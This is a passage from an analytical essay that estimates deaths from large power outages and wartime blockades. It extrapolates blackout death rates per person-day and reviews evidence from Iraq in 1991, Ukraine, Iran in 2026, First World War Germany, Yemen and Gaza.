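With the three-day figure for Spain and the 2,975 for Puerto Rico, the rate is roughly ten deaths per million person-days in all three places. At that rate, Portugal would have had about 40 excess deaths, which is well within Konstantinoudis and Riou's interval, so there is no good evidence that Portugal fared better than Spain.

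Some of the agreement is luck. If the average New Yorker was without power for 18 hours instead of 24, the city's rate rises to 15. Puerto Rico's rate is too high because it counts deaths up to the end of February but days without power only up to the end of December. If both counts stop in December, the registry has 1,427 more deaths than the average of the previous four years. That gives a rate of five, which is probably too low because it doesn't account for the people who left. A fair summary would be a rate somewhere between four and 17.

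It is still surprising that a blackout lasting months had a similar rate to one lasting ten hours. If deaths rise faster than the length of an outage as buffers run out, Puerto Rico should have by far the highest rate. One likely reason it doesn't is that aid kept refilling the buffers. Another is that a sudden blackout kills people in ways that don't recur every day. For example, passengers can be trapped in the subway when the power first fails, but not after the subway has stopped running.

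Deaths may not even depend on person-days without power. In the most remote parts of Puerto Rico, 83 percent of households had no electricity from the storm until the end of the year, a much higher share than in the cities. Yet Kishore and colleagues found no large or significant link between remoteness and the death rate. With only 38 deaths, they could easily have missed one, but their data don't support the idea that twice as long without power means twice as many deaths.

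### Extending the rate to a year

Ten deaths per million people per day is 3,650 per million over a year, or about 0.4 percent of the population. In the United States, which has 340 million people and about 3 million deaths in a normal year, that would be about 1.2 million deaths. A rate of four per million per day would give 0.5 million deaths, and a rate of 17 would give 2.1 million. All three totals are far below the claim that 90 percent of Americans would die.

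A year without power across the United States would be 124 billion person-days, over 400 times Puerto Rico's 280 million. A linear extrapolation that far beyond the data may be badly wrong in either direction.

The estimate could be too high because the Puerto Rican deaths include those caused by the hurricane's other damage. Wind and floods killed some people outright, and blocked roads would have kept patients from hospital even if the power had stayed on. Frail people also tend to die first, so the daily toll might fall as a long blackout went on.

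It is unclear how quickly that would happen. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma in 2017, Florida nursing homes that lost power had roughly 25 percent more deaths than other homes over the first seven days and about 10 percent more over 30 days. Although the percentage fell, the total excess was larger after 30 days than after seven, because an extra 25 percent for seven days equals a little under two normal days' deaths, while an extra 10 percent for 30 days equals three. The blackout had therefore not simply brought forward deaths that were due within the month, even among some of the frailest people in the state.

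The line could be too low because every one of these places had outside help. Restoring power to most Puerto Ricans took more than 200 days, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, and a month after the storm only nine of the island's 68 hospitals had power back. But some dialysis centres brought in generators, water filters and medical supplies from the mainland. People could also leave, and 41 percent of those in the survey who left home because of the hurricane went to the mainland United States. If the mainland had no power either, there would be no equivalent place to get supplies from or move to.

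Food and clean water also never ran out everywhere in any of these blackouts, so none of the deaths in the table came from general starvation. A calculation based on this rate therefore leaves out starvation, the most likely main cause of death in a year-long outage, and can't put an upper limit on the toll.

Weather could raise the death rate much sooner than hunger could. None of the three short blackouts coincided with an extreme heatwave. Stone and colleagues simulated a blackout during such a heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona, a desert city where people rely on air conditioning to survive the summer. In their model, losing power greatly increases heat deaths. This is weaker evidence than a count of deaths, because the simulation has to assume how many people die at indoor temperatures that are rare while air conditioning works. But it is a good reason not to apply the death rate from Spain's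 blackout, which happened in a mild April, to Arizona in July.

Ten deaths per million is a reasonable first guess for a blackout of a few days in one region. For a nationwide outage lasting many months, that figure is much more likely to be too low than too high.

### The 2015 American draft assessment

American officials have used similar arithmetic to estimate deaths from an attack. A working draft of the US government's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) compares threats to homeland security. For physical attacks on the power grid, its low and best estimates are both zero deaths, and its high estimate is 90.

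The 90 deaths are those that Anderson and Bell found in New York. The project team assumed a one-day outage affecting 50 million people, similar to the whole 2003 blackout, which extended into Canada. For the best estimate, the team assumed 2.1 million people would lose power for three hours. It scaled the 90 deaths down by person-days to get 0.48 of a death, then rounded that to zero.

This method understates the deaths even for a one-day outage. New York had only about 8 million of the 50 million people, so using its 90 deaths for the whole area amounts to assuming that nobody died anywhere else. The implied rate is 1.8 deaths per million person-days, about a sixth of New York's. Applying New York's rate to all 50 million people would raise the high estimate to about 560 deaths. The team thought 90 was probably too high because the city is so densely populated and has so many tall buildings,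 which could justify a lower rate for other places but not a rate of zero.

The draft leaves out a nationwide outage. Some earlier studies had considered one lasting at least six months, but the team noted that experts disagreed about whether it was realistic, found too little evidence to estimate its effects, and recommended further research. The range of 0 to 90 deaths therefore applies only to outages lasting a day or less, and does not show that an attack on the grid could never kill many people.

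## Wars in which power systems were attacked

Restoring a power grid is harder in a war than after a hurricane, because repair crews may come under fire and the attacker can strike again after each repair. The attacker may also hit the waterworks, fuel depots and bridges that help keep people alive during an outage. The fighting makes the deaths much harder to count.

Air forces have attacked electricity supplies in many wars since the 1940s. Allied bombing deprived 20 million of Germany's 69.8 million people of public utilities, according to American survey figures in Human Rights Watch's *Objects Attacked*, and left 5.8 million of them severely short of electricity. The American investigators thought epidemics would have followed if Germany had not surrendered when it did. However, countries under attack have often replaced lost power or used less of it. Griffith (1994), in *Strategic Attack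 of National Electrical Systems*, notes that Germany imported Swiss electricity until February 1945, that Japan banned the use of lifts in buildings of fewer than five floors, and that North Vietnam ran on portable generators.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the United Nations imposed economic sanctions. Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food, so the government soon began rationing. An American-led coalition started bombing on 17 January 1991 and stopped at the end of February.

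Before the war, Iraq had 19 main generating stations with a capacity of 9,500 megawatts, nearly twice peak demand. American aircraft flew 215 sorties against the power system, about 1 percent of their total. According to Griffith, the attacks cut generating capacity to less than 300 megawatts, a loss of about 97 percent, and reduced the transmission network to a quarter of its pre-war capability.

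Recovery was slow and uneven. A Harvard University team found that supply was at 23 percent of the pre-war level in April and May. At the end of June, Iraq's industry minister put it at about 20 percent and blamed a lack of spare parts. But a doctor who visited in May told Human Rights Watch that most major cities had electricity for 18 to 20 hours a day. These accounts could both be true if the 23 percent refers to capacity, since that would have covered over 40 percent of pre-war peak demand. Supply was much worse outside the big cities. Karbala had power for only a few hours a day and Najaf had none. A hospital in Najaf ran its generator for three hours a day because fuel was so scarce.

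All of Iraq's water treatment plants needed electricity. About three-quarters had diesel generators, but fuel and spare parts ran short and maintenance workers could not always get to work. In March, the World Health Organization estimated that Baghdad's water supply was 5 percent of its pre-war level. In Basra, the second-largest city, a former resident saw people collecting water from puddles in the road.

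Sewage systems depended on electricity too. Baghdad's had 252 pumping stations, 192 of them with generators. When the generators stopped, sewage backed up into houses and formed large pools around the pumping stations. An engineer who had worked in Basra said that the pipes there lay up to seven metres underground, so pumps had to keep lifting the sewage back up on its way to the treatment works.

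Restoring power alone would not have made the water safe. Bombing had also damaged six chlorine factories, and the one due to reopen in June could supply only a fifth of the 50 tons Iraq needed each day. Witnesses described direct hits on water treatment plants in Basra and on food warehouses and flour mills elsewhere. These attacks, together with the sanctions, make it difficult to say how many later deaths resulted from the loss of electricity.

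Hospitals reported the kinds of illness that dirty water causes. In May, the director of a 325-bed hospital in a poor district of Baghdad told visiting doctors that about 20 children a day were dying there of severe gastroenteritis (infection of the stomach and gut). Doctors in Karbala were seeing three to four times the usual number of cases for summer. During the bombing, every premature baby at the Baghdad hospital had died because the intensive care unit had no power. These reports are good evidence of how people died, but they cover too few hospitals to give a national total. Families may also have brought sick children to these hospitals because others had closed, which would have raised their counts.

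Griffith, a US Air Force major whom the Iraqis shot down on 19 January and held prisoner for 42 days, saw how little the blackout affected its intended targets. Most of the places where the Iraqis held him had no electricity, but a military intelligence bunker never lost power while he was there, and an intelligence headquarters had lights and a working lift. He concluded that attacking national power systems makes sense only to slow arms production in a long war against a country without outside help, and that the United States should reject such attacks in the near future.

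Griffith's study also repeats an estimate by William Arkin, a military analyst working for Greenpeace, that the loss of electricity caused 70,000 deaths.

### How Daponte estimated 111,000 deaths

The best-known estimate comes from *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* by the demographer Daponte (1993). The study, which received funding from Greenpeace, divides the deaths of 1991 by cause.

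| Cause | Deaths | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killed in the war | 56,000 | Midpoint of Arkin's range of 49,000 to 63,000 |
| Civilians killed directly in the war | 3,500 | Eyewitness reports and Iraqi government figures |
| Violence in the uprisings after the war | 35,000 | An estimate that Arkin and the US Census Bureau both reached |
| Later health effects | 111,000 | Infant deaths in a survey, extended to all ages |

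To estimate how many civilians were killed directly, Daponte compared two lists, one built from eyewitness accounts (2,665 deaths) and one from the Iraqi government (2,278). Each list could have missed deaths, so Daponte took the higher figure for each province. The higher figures added up to 3,664, which Daponte rounded down to 3,500 to allow for some overreporting.

The figure of 111,000 deaths is an estimate rather than a count. Daponte first projected the population from the 1987 census to 18.4 million in 1991. Two pre-war surveys had found infant mortality falling fast, which suggested that without the war, 37 of every 1,000 babies would have died before their first birthday in 1991. Daponte then used the matching model life table, a standard set of death rates for every age in a population with that level of infant mortality. Applying those rates to the projected population gave about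 110,000 expected deaths in 1991 without the war.

A survey in August 1991 put infant mortality at 93 per 1,000. Daponte chose the model life table that matched this higher rate, applied it to everyone who had survived the violence, and subtracted the expected deaths. This left 111,000 deaths, including 70,000 among children under 15 and 8,500 among people over 65.

The other 32,500 were between 15 and 64. The survey hadn't measured deaths in this age group, so the number rests on the assumption that adult deaths rise with infant deaths after a war as they do from richer to poorer countries in peacetime. That is doubtful for deaths from dirty water, which mostly kills small children. Daponte acknowledged that the tables might not fit a country after a war. The calculation also applies the survey's death rates to the whole year, assuming they were too low for the first half and too high for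 the second.

The US Census Bureau estimated 70,000 deaths from health effects, using infant mortality of 67 per 1,000 live births before the war and 81 after it. That rise is only a quarter of Daponte's, but the Bureau's death total is nearly two-thirds as large. The Bureau used a somewhat different population, but that is unlikely to explain a mismatch this large.

Indirect deaths made up 54 percent of all deaths in the table, or 43 percent with the Census Bureau's estimate of 70,000 indirect deaths instead of 111,000. People often compare the 111,000 with the 3,500 direct civilian deaths, a ratio of about 32 to one, but that leaves out soldiers, who made up most of the direct deaths.

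### The 1991 child mortality survey

Daponte's post-war rate came from the International Study Team, a group of about 50 volunteer researchers. Ascherio, Chase and colleagues published the results in *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1992). The researchers chose 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households to represent the country and asked mothers about children born since 1985. The analysis covered 16,076 births and 768 deaths.

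From 1985 to 1990, about 43 of every 1,000 children in Iraq died before the age of five. From January to August 1991, the rate was 128. Ascherio and colleagues calculated that 46,900 more children died in those eight months than would have died at the earlier rate. Over a full year, that pace would mean about 70,000 extra deaths, which matches Daponte's figure for children. Both figures depend on the same interviews, so their agreement does little to confirm either one.

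The survey probably overestimated the increase. Its pre-war infant mortality of about 33 was well below the low 40s that two larger surveys had found, possibly because mothers were less likely to mention children who had died years earlier. Daponte also noticed that the team had dropped 96 births with missing information. Because 35 of those children had died, this removed less than 1 percent of the births but more than 4 percent of the deaths. Daponte therefore rejected the survey's pre-war rate but kept its post-war rate as the best available.

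Forecasts from that spring were much higher. The Harvard team that visited in April and May projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die over the following year from the delayed effects of the war and sanctions, and described this as a doubling of child mortality. Daponte's peacetime estimate was 35,000 deaths a year among all children under 15, and doubling that gives 70,000, far below 170,000.

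### Do later surveys overturn the 1991 figures?

In 1999 a much larger survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, seemed to confirm that child mortality had soared in 1991 and stayed high. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Both opponents of the sanctions and supporters of the 2003 invasion used the survey.

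*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) argues that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the UNICEF survey of child mortality. The government supplied the interviewers in the centre and south of the country, where most Iraqis lived. Surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2011, after the government fell, asked women about all the children they had ever had. They found child mortality of around 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s, compared with well over 100 in the UNICEF survey, and only a slight increase for 1990 to 1991.

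Tim Dyson had earlier taken the opposite view in *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006), where he called it far-fetched to suspect the government of tampering and concluded that child mortality had almost certainly risen sharply in 1991. At that time only the 2004 survey contradicted this, and it had serious flaws. Interviews took a median of 83 minutes in a dangerous country, and so few women reported child deaths that the organisers sent interviewers back to every household. When a second new survey also showed no sharp rise, Dyson accepted in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009) that there probably hadn't been one.

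The case against the sanctions figures looks very strong, because they depended on a sustained rise in child mortality that does not appear in any of the later surveys. Ascherio and colleagues did not rely on the UNICEF survey for their 1991 estimate, and Dyson and Cetorelli do not accuse them of fraud, but the later surveys also cover 1991 and count against that estimate. The table below shows how the estimated number of deaths changes with the size of the rise in mortality. The last column is a rough calculation that converts the 46,900 deaths in eight months to 70,000 a year and scales them by the size of each rise.

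| Survey | Deaths under five per 1,000 births before the war | In 1991 | Implied extra child deaths in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | 43 | 128 | 70,000 |
| UNICEF, 1999 | 66 | 118 | 43,000 |
| Iraq Living Conditions Survey, 2004 | 36 | 38 | 1,700 |

The 2004 survey certainly missed some deaths, but that doesn't explain the difference by itself. If mothers had left out the same proportion of deaths in every year, the rates would all be too low but would still show a doubling. To hide a doubling, mothers would have had to leave out children who died in 1991 about twice as often as those who died in 1990. Dyson suspected in 2006 that this had happened because of food rationing, which began in September 1990. That is possible, but the same distortion would have to affect the 2006 and 2011 surveys.

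Those two surveys are weak in a different way, because they took place so long after 1991. The oldest women in the 2011 survey were 49 and had been 29 in 1991, so its figures for that year exclude children born to older mothers. All the later surveys missed mothers who had died or left Iraq.

UNICEF ran the 1999 survey in the Kurdish north itself, without the Iraqi government, so the results there are a useful check. Child deaths in the north peaked at 128 per 1,000 in 1991 and fell to 68 by 1993. The survey's national and regional rates imply that the northern rate in 1990 was about 94. The north had about a fifth of the population, so its increase alone would have raised the national rate by about seven per 1,000, or nearly 6,000 extra child deaths. That is more than three times the number the 2004 survey implies for the whole country. The true toll was therefore probably higher than the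 figure in the bottom row of the table.

But electricity may have had little to do with the deaths in the north. Government forces were fighting a Kurdish uprising there in 1991, and many people fled. The International Study Team also found the greatest increase in deaths in the north. If power loss had been the main cause of the extra deaths across Iraq, there would be no obvious reason for the region with the uprising to be the worst hit.

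The surveys undermine Daponte's figure of 111,000 as well as the later claims about sanctions, because that figure depends on infant mortality having more than doubled, which now looks unlikely. Dyson and Cetorelli think the 1991 survey probably understated the death rate before the war and overstated it afterwards. The evidence still supports some increase, from a few thousand extra child deaths to perhaps a few tens of thousands. As a rough check, a hundred days without power for all 18.4 million Iraqis would cause between 7,000 and 31,000 deaths at the rate found in measured blackouts.

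The indirect share is just as uncertain. If the only extra child deaths were the nearly 6,000 implied by the northern data, and the ratio of child deaths to deaths at other ages was the same as in Daponte's estimate, there would have been about 9,000 indirect deaths. The indirect share would then fall from 54 percent to 9 percent, and deaths in combat and the uprisings would account for nearly all the rest.

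Even a perfect count of the extra deaths would not show how many the bombing of power stations caused. In a later article, *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties*, Daponte (2007) accepts that separating the effects of war from those of sanctions in Iraq can be impossible. The data therefore cannot support Arkin's attribution of 70,000 deaths to the lack of electricity.

### Ukraine since 2022

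Russia began systematic missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022. In the first winter it aimed mainly at the substations that connect power stations to cities, and in spring 2024 it turned to the power stations themselves. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in June 2024 that Ukraine had lost 9,000 megawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand.

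Outside help has enabled Ukraine to keep much of its power system running. It joined its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, so it can import electricity when its own stations fail. European governments and companies have donated transformers, generators and parts from disused power stations. Crews have repeatedly restored supply after attacks, but Russia has then hit the same sites again.

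In the winter of 2025–2026, temperatures in Kyiv fell as low as −25°C, and heating failed for days at a time in some districts. Many of the city's flats get their heat through pipes from combined heat and power plants, so a strike on one plant can cut off both heat and electricity. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026), Zelensky said Russia had launched 738 missiles, nearly 19,000 attack drones and more than 14,600 guided bombs in three months. These figures cover every kind of target, including the front line.

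On 6 March the city administration said it had no record of anyone dying from cold because of a power or heating cut. It had recorded isolated deaths from hypothermia since January, but said the victims, most of them homeless, had been exposed to the cold outdoors. Rumours had linked the cuts to several other deaths, including an 82-year-old man's and an 88-year-old woman's. The authorities said forensic examinations showed that both had died of chronic heart disease.

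A doctor would expect many deaths from cold flats to be recorded as heart disease. Michele Heisler, medical director of Physicians for Human Rights, told the Kyiv Independent that cold narrows the blood vessels, raises blood pressure and makes blood more likely to clot. Risks to the heart and lungs begin when the indoor temperature falls below about 18°C, whereas hypothermia becomes a danger only below about 9°C. A count limited to hypothermia would therefore miss most of the deaths caused by cold.

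A volunteer who visited elderly residents in Kyiv also doubted the official figure, and described people sitting in hats and scarves in freezing flats and residents who couldn't get out for medicine when the lifts stopped. This account shows that many people were at risk, but not how many died.

The city's figure of zero does not rule out a substantial number of deaths. If Kyiv's roughly 3 million residents each lost power for a total of ten days over the winter, the rate from measured blackouts would give between 120 and 510 deaths. About 8,000 people die there in an ordinary winter, so this would be an increase of 1.5 to 6 percent, which a bad influenza season could easily produce. The ten days are an assumption, and the rate was measured in places that were not at −25°C.

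An excess-mortality study would be the natural way to find these deaths, but it would be harder in Ukraine than in Spain. Ukraine last held a census in 2001, and millions of people have left their homes since 2022. In Puerto Rico, a much smaller movement of people more than doubled the estimated excess. A winter of repeated attacks would also leave no normal weeks for comparison, because the effects of one outage would overlap with those of the next. Heisler said that the risk of death peaks five or six days after severe cold and can stay elevated for about 23 days. Researchers might do better to compare districts that lost heating with districts that kept it, as the Tokyo study did with electricity.

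### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The US Navy has blockaded Iranian shipping since 13 April, and fighting has resumed at intervals. By mid-July, attacks had disabled about 4,200 megawatts of generating capacity, according to the head of Iran's state electricity company, cited in The Yeshiva World's *Iran's Power Grid Under Heavy Strain After War Damage, Heat Wave* (2026).

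More strikes on the power system followed in the south. On 17 July, the Associated Press' *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026) reported that the energy ministry had acknowledged such attacks for the first time in that American campaign but had not said what was hit. The southern provinces were experiencing extreme heat. The ministry asked people to switch off their air conditioners at peak hours to keep the grid stable, according to Naharnet's *Iran urges citizens to cut electricity use after US strikes* (2026).

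*How Iranians suffer after US destroyed Iran's power grid*, an opinion article by the Iranian-born American grid engineer Amin, gives a higher estimate of the damage. It cites a BBC Persian report of damage at more than 2,000 points on the system and Iranian officials' figure of nearly 7,000 megawatts. Scheduled two-hour power cuts were lasting four or six hours. Amin also argues that the strikes broke the laws of war, a legal opinion that does not bear on how many people died.

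Both capacity figures may be right, since the lower one predates the mid-July strikes. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock* still gave 4,200 megawatts on 26 November. Engineers could have repaired the later damage by then, or the newspaper could have repeated an old number.

Iran had more than 90,000 megawatts of capacity before the war, so even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the total. The damage to its gas supply may matter more. Iran generates 86 percent of its electricity from gas, and attacks damaged four gas processing plants. Amin estimates that Iran lost 20 to 25 percent of its gas production.

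Iran was also short of electricity before the war. Amin cites an estimate by the Iranian parliament's research centre that the shortfall this summer would be 10,000 to 18,000 megawatts, and attributes the shortfall to underinvestment, subsidised prices, debt and sanctions. If that estimate excludes war damage, the direct hits on power stations account for a fifth to two-fifths of the missing capacity. In that case, many of the blackouts would have happened without the attacks, so it would be wrong to attribute all the deaths during them to the attacks.

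By late November the state electricity company was planning nationwide cuts of two hours every other day from 1 December, and two hours every day if the weather turned colder. Pupils in Mashhad were already sitting in dark classrooms. Power cuts also stop the water in tall buildings. But these cuts are too short to exhaust most buffers, so they should be much less dangerous than one continuous outage of the same total length, except for people who depend on a medical machine at home or can't cope with even a few hours of heat at 45°C.

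Iran's health ministry said on 17 July that the American strikes had killed at least 38 people and wounded more than 400. These are casualties of the strikes themselves. Estimating deaths from the power cuts would require daily death registrations for the southern provinces in July, temperatures, and the hours of each cut, because the heatwave would have killed people even with the power on.

### What the three wars have in common and where they differ

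| | Iraq, 1991 | Ukraine, 2022–2026 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity lost | About 97 percent | 9,000 megawatts by June 2024, half of peak winter demand | 4,200 to 7,000 megawatts, under a tenth |
| Typical outage | Near-total for weeks, partial for months | Repeated cuts, with heating off for days in parts of Kyiv | Scheduled cuts of two hours, sometimes four to six |
| Outside supplies | UN sanctions, severe shortage of parts | Imported electricity and donated equipment | US naval blockade |
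| Main weather risk | Disease in the hot months after the war | Cold, down to −25°C in Kyiv | Heat of about 45°C, then winter cold |

Of the differences between these wars, the length of the outages and the failure of water systems are the easiest to defend as causes of death. In Iraq, witnesses and inspectors traced each step from bombed power stations to stopped pumps, sewage in the streets and children with gastroenteritis. The number of deaths is disputed, but this mechanism is not. Iraq also lost the chlorine that might have made its remaining water safe. Power cuts that last two hours at a time don't lead to the same sequence.

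Spare parts and imports affect how long an outage lasts. According to Human Rights Watch, 500 engineers and technicians had four of the six units at Iraq's largest power station running again within seven weeks of the ceasefire. But national supply barely changed between April and June, and the industry minister blamed the shortage of parts. CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis 1991*, the International Study Team's report, listed parts for power, water and sewage systems alongside food and medicine among Iraq's desperate needs. Ukraine has suffered attacks for much longer and has kept its system working with outside help. This help has probably saved lives, though nobody can observe how Ukraine would have fared without it.

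Iran is more like Iraq in this respect, since a blockade could delay replacement equipment. But it still has most of its power stations and has land borders with several countries. The shortage of parts would matter much more if the attacks became heavier.

Age probably affects who dies. Almost half of Iraqis were under 16 in 1990, and small children are the most vulnerable to diarrhoea. About one in six Ukrainians was over 65 before the invasion, and older people are the most vulnerable to cold. These vulnerabilities are medically well established, but the wars don't provide a good test of their effect, because researchers in Iraq surveyed young children and inferred the deaths of adults, while journalists in Kyiv have mostly looked at older people.

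The evidence on climate is weaker still. The coalition bombed Iraq in winter, but aid agencies were most afraid of the coming summer, when infections would spread faster. In Kyiv the threat was immediate, because a flat without heating can become dangerously cold within days. These cases don't show whether a week without power is worse at −25°C or at 45°C, because no comparable death counts exist for the two conditions.

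Comparing death tolls between the three countries would be misleading because the methods differ. Iraq's highest estimate comes from a model based on a survey of children, while Kyiv's zero is a count of certified deaths from cold. If analysts had applied Kyiv's method to Iraq, they would probably have found very few deaths from the bombing of power stations, because a child who died of gastroenteritis would have been recorded only as a gastroenteritis death.

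## Deaths from blockade, siege and hunger in war

In 1991 Iraqis lost electricity, spare parts and imported food at about the same time, so nobody can say how many died from each loss. In other wars hunger caused more of the harm, and researchers have sometimes counted deaths from hunger separately from those caused by weapons.

### How war leads to hunger and death

Armies can cause hunger by burning or requisitioning crops, or by conscripting farm workers and commandeering horses. If soldiers empty a village's grain store, hunger begins almost at once, but an unsown field causes hunger only when the harvest would have come in. *The Allied Food Blockade of Germany* cites an estimate that 365,000 people in Austrian-occupied Serbia died of hunger and typhus after the army's requisitions in 1916.

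Blockades and sieges stop existing food from reaching people. A blockade closes a whole country or region to trade, while a siege surrounds a town. In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces besieged the city of El Fasher for 18 months and weakened its people through starvation, according to CSIS's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts*. They captured it in October 2025. Devi (2026) reports in *Health and war in Sudan* that the takeover may have killed more people than the whole war in Gaza. The people shot by the fighters count as direct deaths, even if hunger had left them too weak to escape.

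Two smaller Sudanese towns, Kadugli and Dilling, were under siege from mid-2025 until early 2026. After the sieges broke, the famine monitor FEWS NET (2026) lowered its assessment from possible famine to emergency. It did so partly because traders and aid agencies had brought in supplies, but also because many residents had left and many others had probably died, so a town can drop out of the famine category without its remaining people being much better fed.

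People can also starve when food is on sale if they have lost their income. Yemen already imported roughly 90 percent of its food when its civil war escalated in 2015. Hanna, Bohl and Moyer (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of War in Yemen*, a study for the UN Development Programme, conclude that Yemenis go hungry mainly because they can't afford food rather than because the country has none. The war halted the oil exports that had earned foreign currency, importers struggled to get credit, and transport became more expensive.

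In all these situations, infections usually kill more people than starvation. People in a shortage normally still eat something, so starving to death takes months. Well before then, undernutrition weakens the immune system and the lining of the gut, and a child may die of measles, pneumonia or diarrhoea that a well-fed child would survive. Diarrhoea also stops the gut from absorbing the little food people have. Many hungry people move to crowded camps with dirty water, where infections spread faster.

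Yemen had the largest cholera outbreak in modern history, with over 2 million suspected cases between October 2016 and November 2019. *Civil war and death in Yemen* (Guha Sapir, Ogbu and colleagues, 2022) gives a total of 3,886 cholera deaths, or about one for every 500 to 600 cases. Most of Yemen's indirect deaths must therefore have had causes that attracted less attention than cholera.

### Germany in the First World War

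Britain and France began blockading Germany in August 1914, and by 1918 German imports had fallen to about a fifth of their pre-war volume. Cox's *The blockade in the first World War* gives a range of 424,000 to 763,000 civilian deaths, or 0.5 to 1 percent of the population.

The higher figure comes from the German health authorities, who blamed the blockade for 762,796 deaths in a December 1918 report. They had to estimate deaths in the second half of that year from those in the first half, and Germany was then campaigning for an end to the blockade. The lower figure comes from a 1928 German study, which covered only civilians over age one and left out about 209,000 deaths from influenza. Both totals include people who died of wartime hardship that the blockade didn't cause.

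The historian Alan Kramer argues in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2020) that the blockade was not the main reason for hunger in Germany. German experts calculated in 1914 that the country imported only about 20 percent of its calories, though 42 percent of its fats. Domestic farming then declined. Two-thirds of male farm workers joined the army, which also took the horses, and the area under wheat and potatoes shrank by nearly a third. Farmers hid food or fed it to their animals because the state had capped prices. Russia had exported food before the war, yet its cities were short of food by 1916, for similar reasons and because its transport system collapsed.

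Kramer also points out that much of Germany's lost trade had been with countries it was now fighting, which would have refused to sell to it even without a naval blockade. This matters for assigning blame, but much less for estimating how many people die when a country loses its imports.

He concludes that domestic causes probably reduced the food supply more than economic warfare did. That doesn't mean they caused more than half of the deaths. If people could have survived either the loss of imports or the poor harvests, but not both, then each was a "but for" cause of the same deaths. The blockade's share of the missing food therefore can't be converted into a share of the deaths.

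About 2 million German soldiers died in the war, most of them from weapons. If hardship killed 424,000 to 763,000 civilians, indirect deaths would be roughly 17 to 28 percent of the total. This is well below the usual 80 percent, even though the war lasted four years and much of the urban population went hungry.

### Yemen's two death tolls

Hanna and colleagues estimated that the war in Yemen would have caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, of which 154,000 were direct and 223,000 (59 percent) were indirect.

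The total for Yemen comes from International Futures, a computer model that links population, farming, health, the economy and eight other systems. The model simulated Yemen with and without the war, and the difference between the two runs gave the deaths due to the war. The direct deaths came from a database of reported violence. The indirect deaths are an estimate rather than a count, and depend on how the model converts lost income, food and clean water into deaths.

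The breakdown seems to call for caution because the study counts 259,000 children under five among the dead, 36,000 more than all the indirect deaths. Even if everyone who died indirectly were under five, children that young would still make up 23 percent of the people killed by violence, which seems high.

Guha Sapir and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They combined 91 household surveys from 2012 to 2019, compared death rates before and after the war escalated in 2015, and then added the reported violent deaths. They estimated 168,212 excess deaths for 2015 to 2019, 67 percent of them from violence, which leaves about 55,000 indirect deaths.

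That figure of 55,000 is very uncertain. It depends on a rise in the surveyed death rate from 0.19 to 0.20 per 10,000 people per day, and the two intervals (0.17 to 0.22 and 0.17 to 0.24) overlap almost completely. In a population of about 27 million, a change of 0.01 in either rate moves the five-year total by about 50,000 deaths. Using the regional average of 0.16 as the baseline would have given about 200,000 indirect deaths and raised the indirect share from 33 to 64 percent.

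More than half of the surveys left out places that were too dangerous or difficult to reach, which probably made the estimated wartime death rate too low. The surveys also recorded deaths from all causes, so adding the violent deaths afterwards may have counted some of them twice. Yemen may well have had more indirect than direct deaths, but neither study establishes this.

Hanna and colleagues also projected that the toll would reach 1.3 million by 2030 if the war continued at a constant intensity. The indirect share would rise to 73 percent, because poverty and malnutrition would accumulate while the fighting got no worse. If the war had instead ended after 2021 and the country had recovered slowly, the war's after-effects would still have killed 503,000 more people by 2030.

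### Hunger far from the fighting

A war can also raise the price of food in countries that have no part in it. Before the 2026 war, about a fifth of the world's oil and roughly a third of the fertiliser shipped by sea passed through the Strait of Hormuz, on Iran's southern coast. The US Navy's blockade applies to Iranian shipping, but any wider disruption in the strait would affect farmers and shoppers who buy nothing from Iran. Higher fuel prices raise the cost of ploughing and transport within weeks. A fertiliser shortage takes longer to have an effect because it reduces the yield of the next crop, after the one already in the ground.

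People in poor importing countries who already spend most of their income on food would be most at risk. The number of deaths would depend on how long prices stayed high, whether governments and aid agencies made up the shortfall, and how healthy people were beforehand.

Projections of hunger are easy to misread as projections of deaths. Hanna and colleagues used a model to estimate that by 2021 the war in Yemen had left 8.6 million more people undernourished and had caused 223,000 indirect deaths over about seven years, or one death for every 39 additional hungry people. Medical care and water supplies had also deteriorated in Yemen, so the number of deaths per hungry person could be much lower in a country that has only suffered a rise in prices.

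### New studies of Gaza, Tigray and Sudan

The best recent evidence comes from a survey of 2,000 households in Gaza that Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues organised around the New Year of 2025 (*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, 2026). Interviewers listed everyone who had lived in each household the day before the war began, 9,729 people in all, and asked what had happened to them.

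The researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths (63,600 to 86,800) up to 5 January 2025. They also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, about 7,700 of which they would have expected without a war. The remaining 8,540 (4,540 to 12,500) were excess deaths, and made up 10 percent of violent and excess non-violent deaths combined. An earlier projection suggested there could be four non-violent deaths for every violent one, which would have meant about 300,000 non-violent deaths.

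The non-violent estimate is based on only 64 deaths in the sample and is probably too low. Interviewers couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they relied on people who had fled those places. They also missed households in which everyone had died. Conditions later became much worse, and international monitors declared a famine in Gaza City in August 2025. Spagat and colleagues think the ratio of non-violent to violent deaths has probably risen since the survey.

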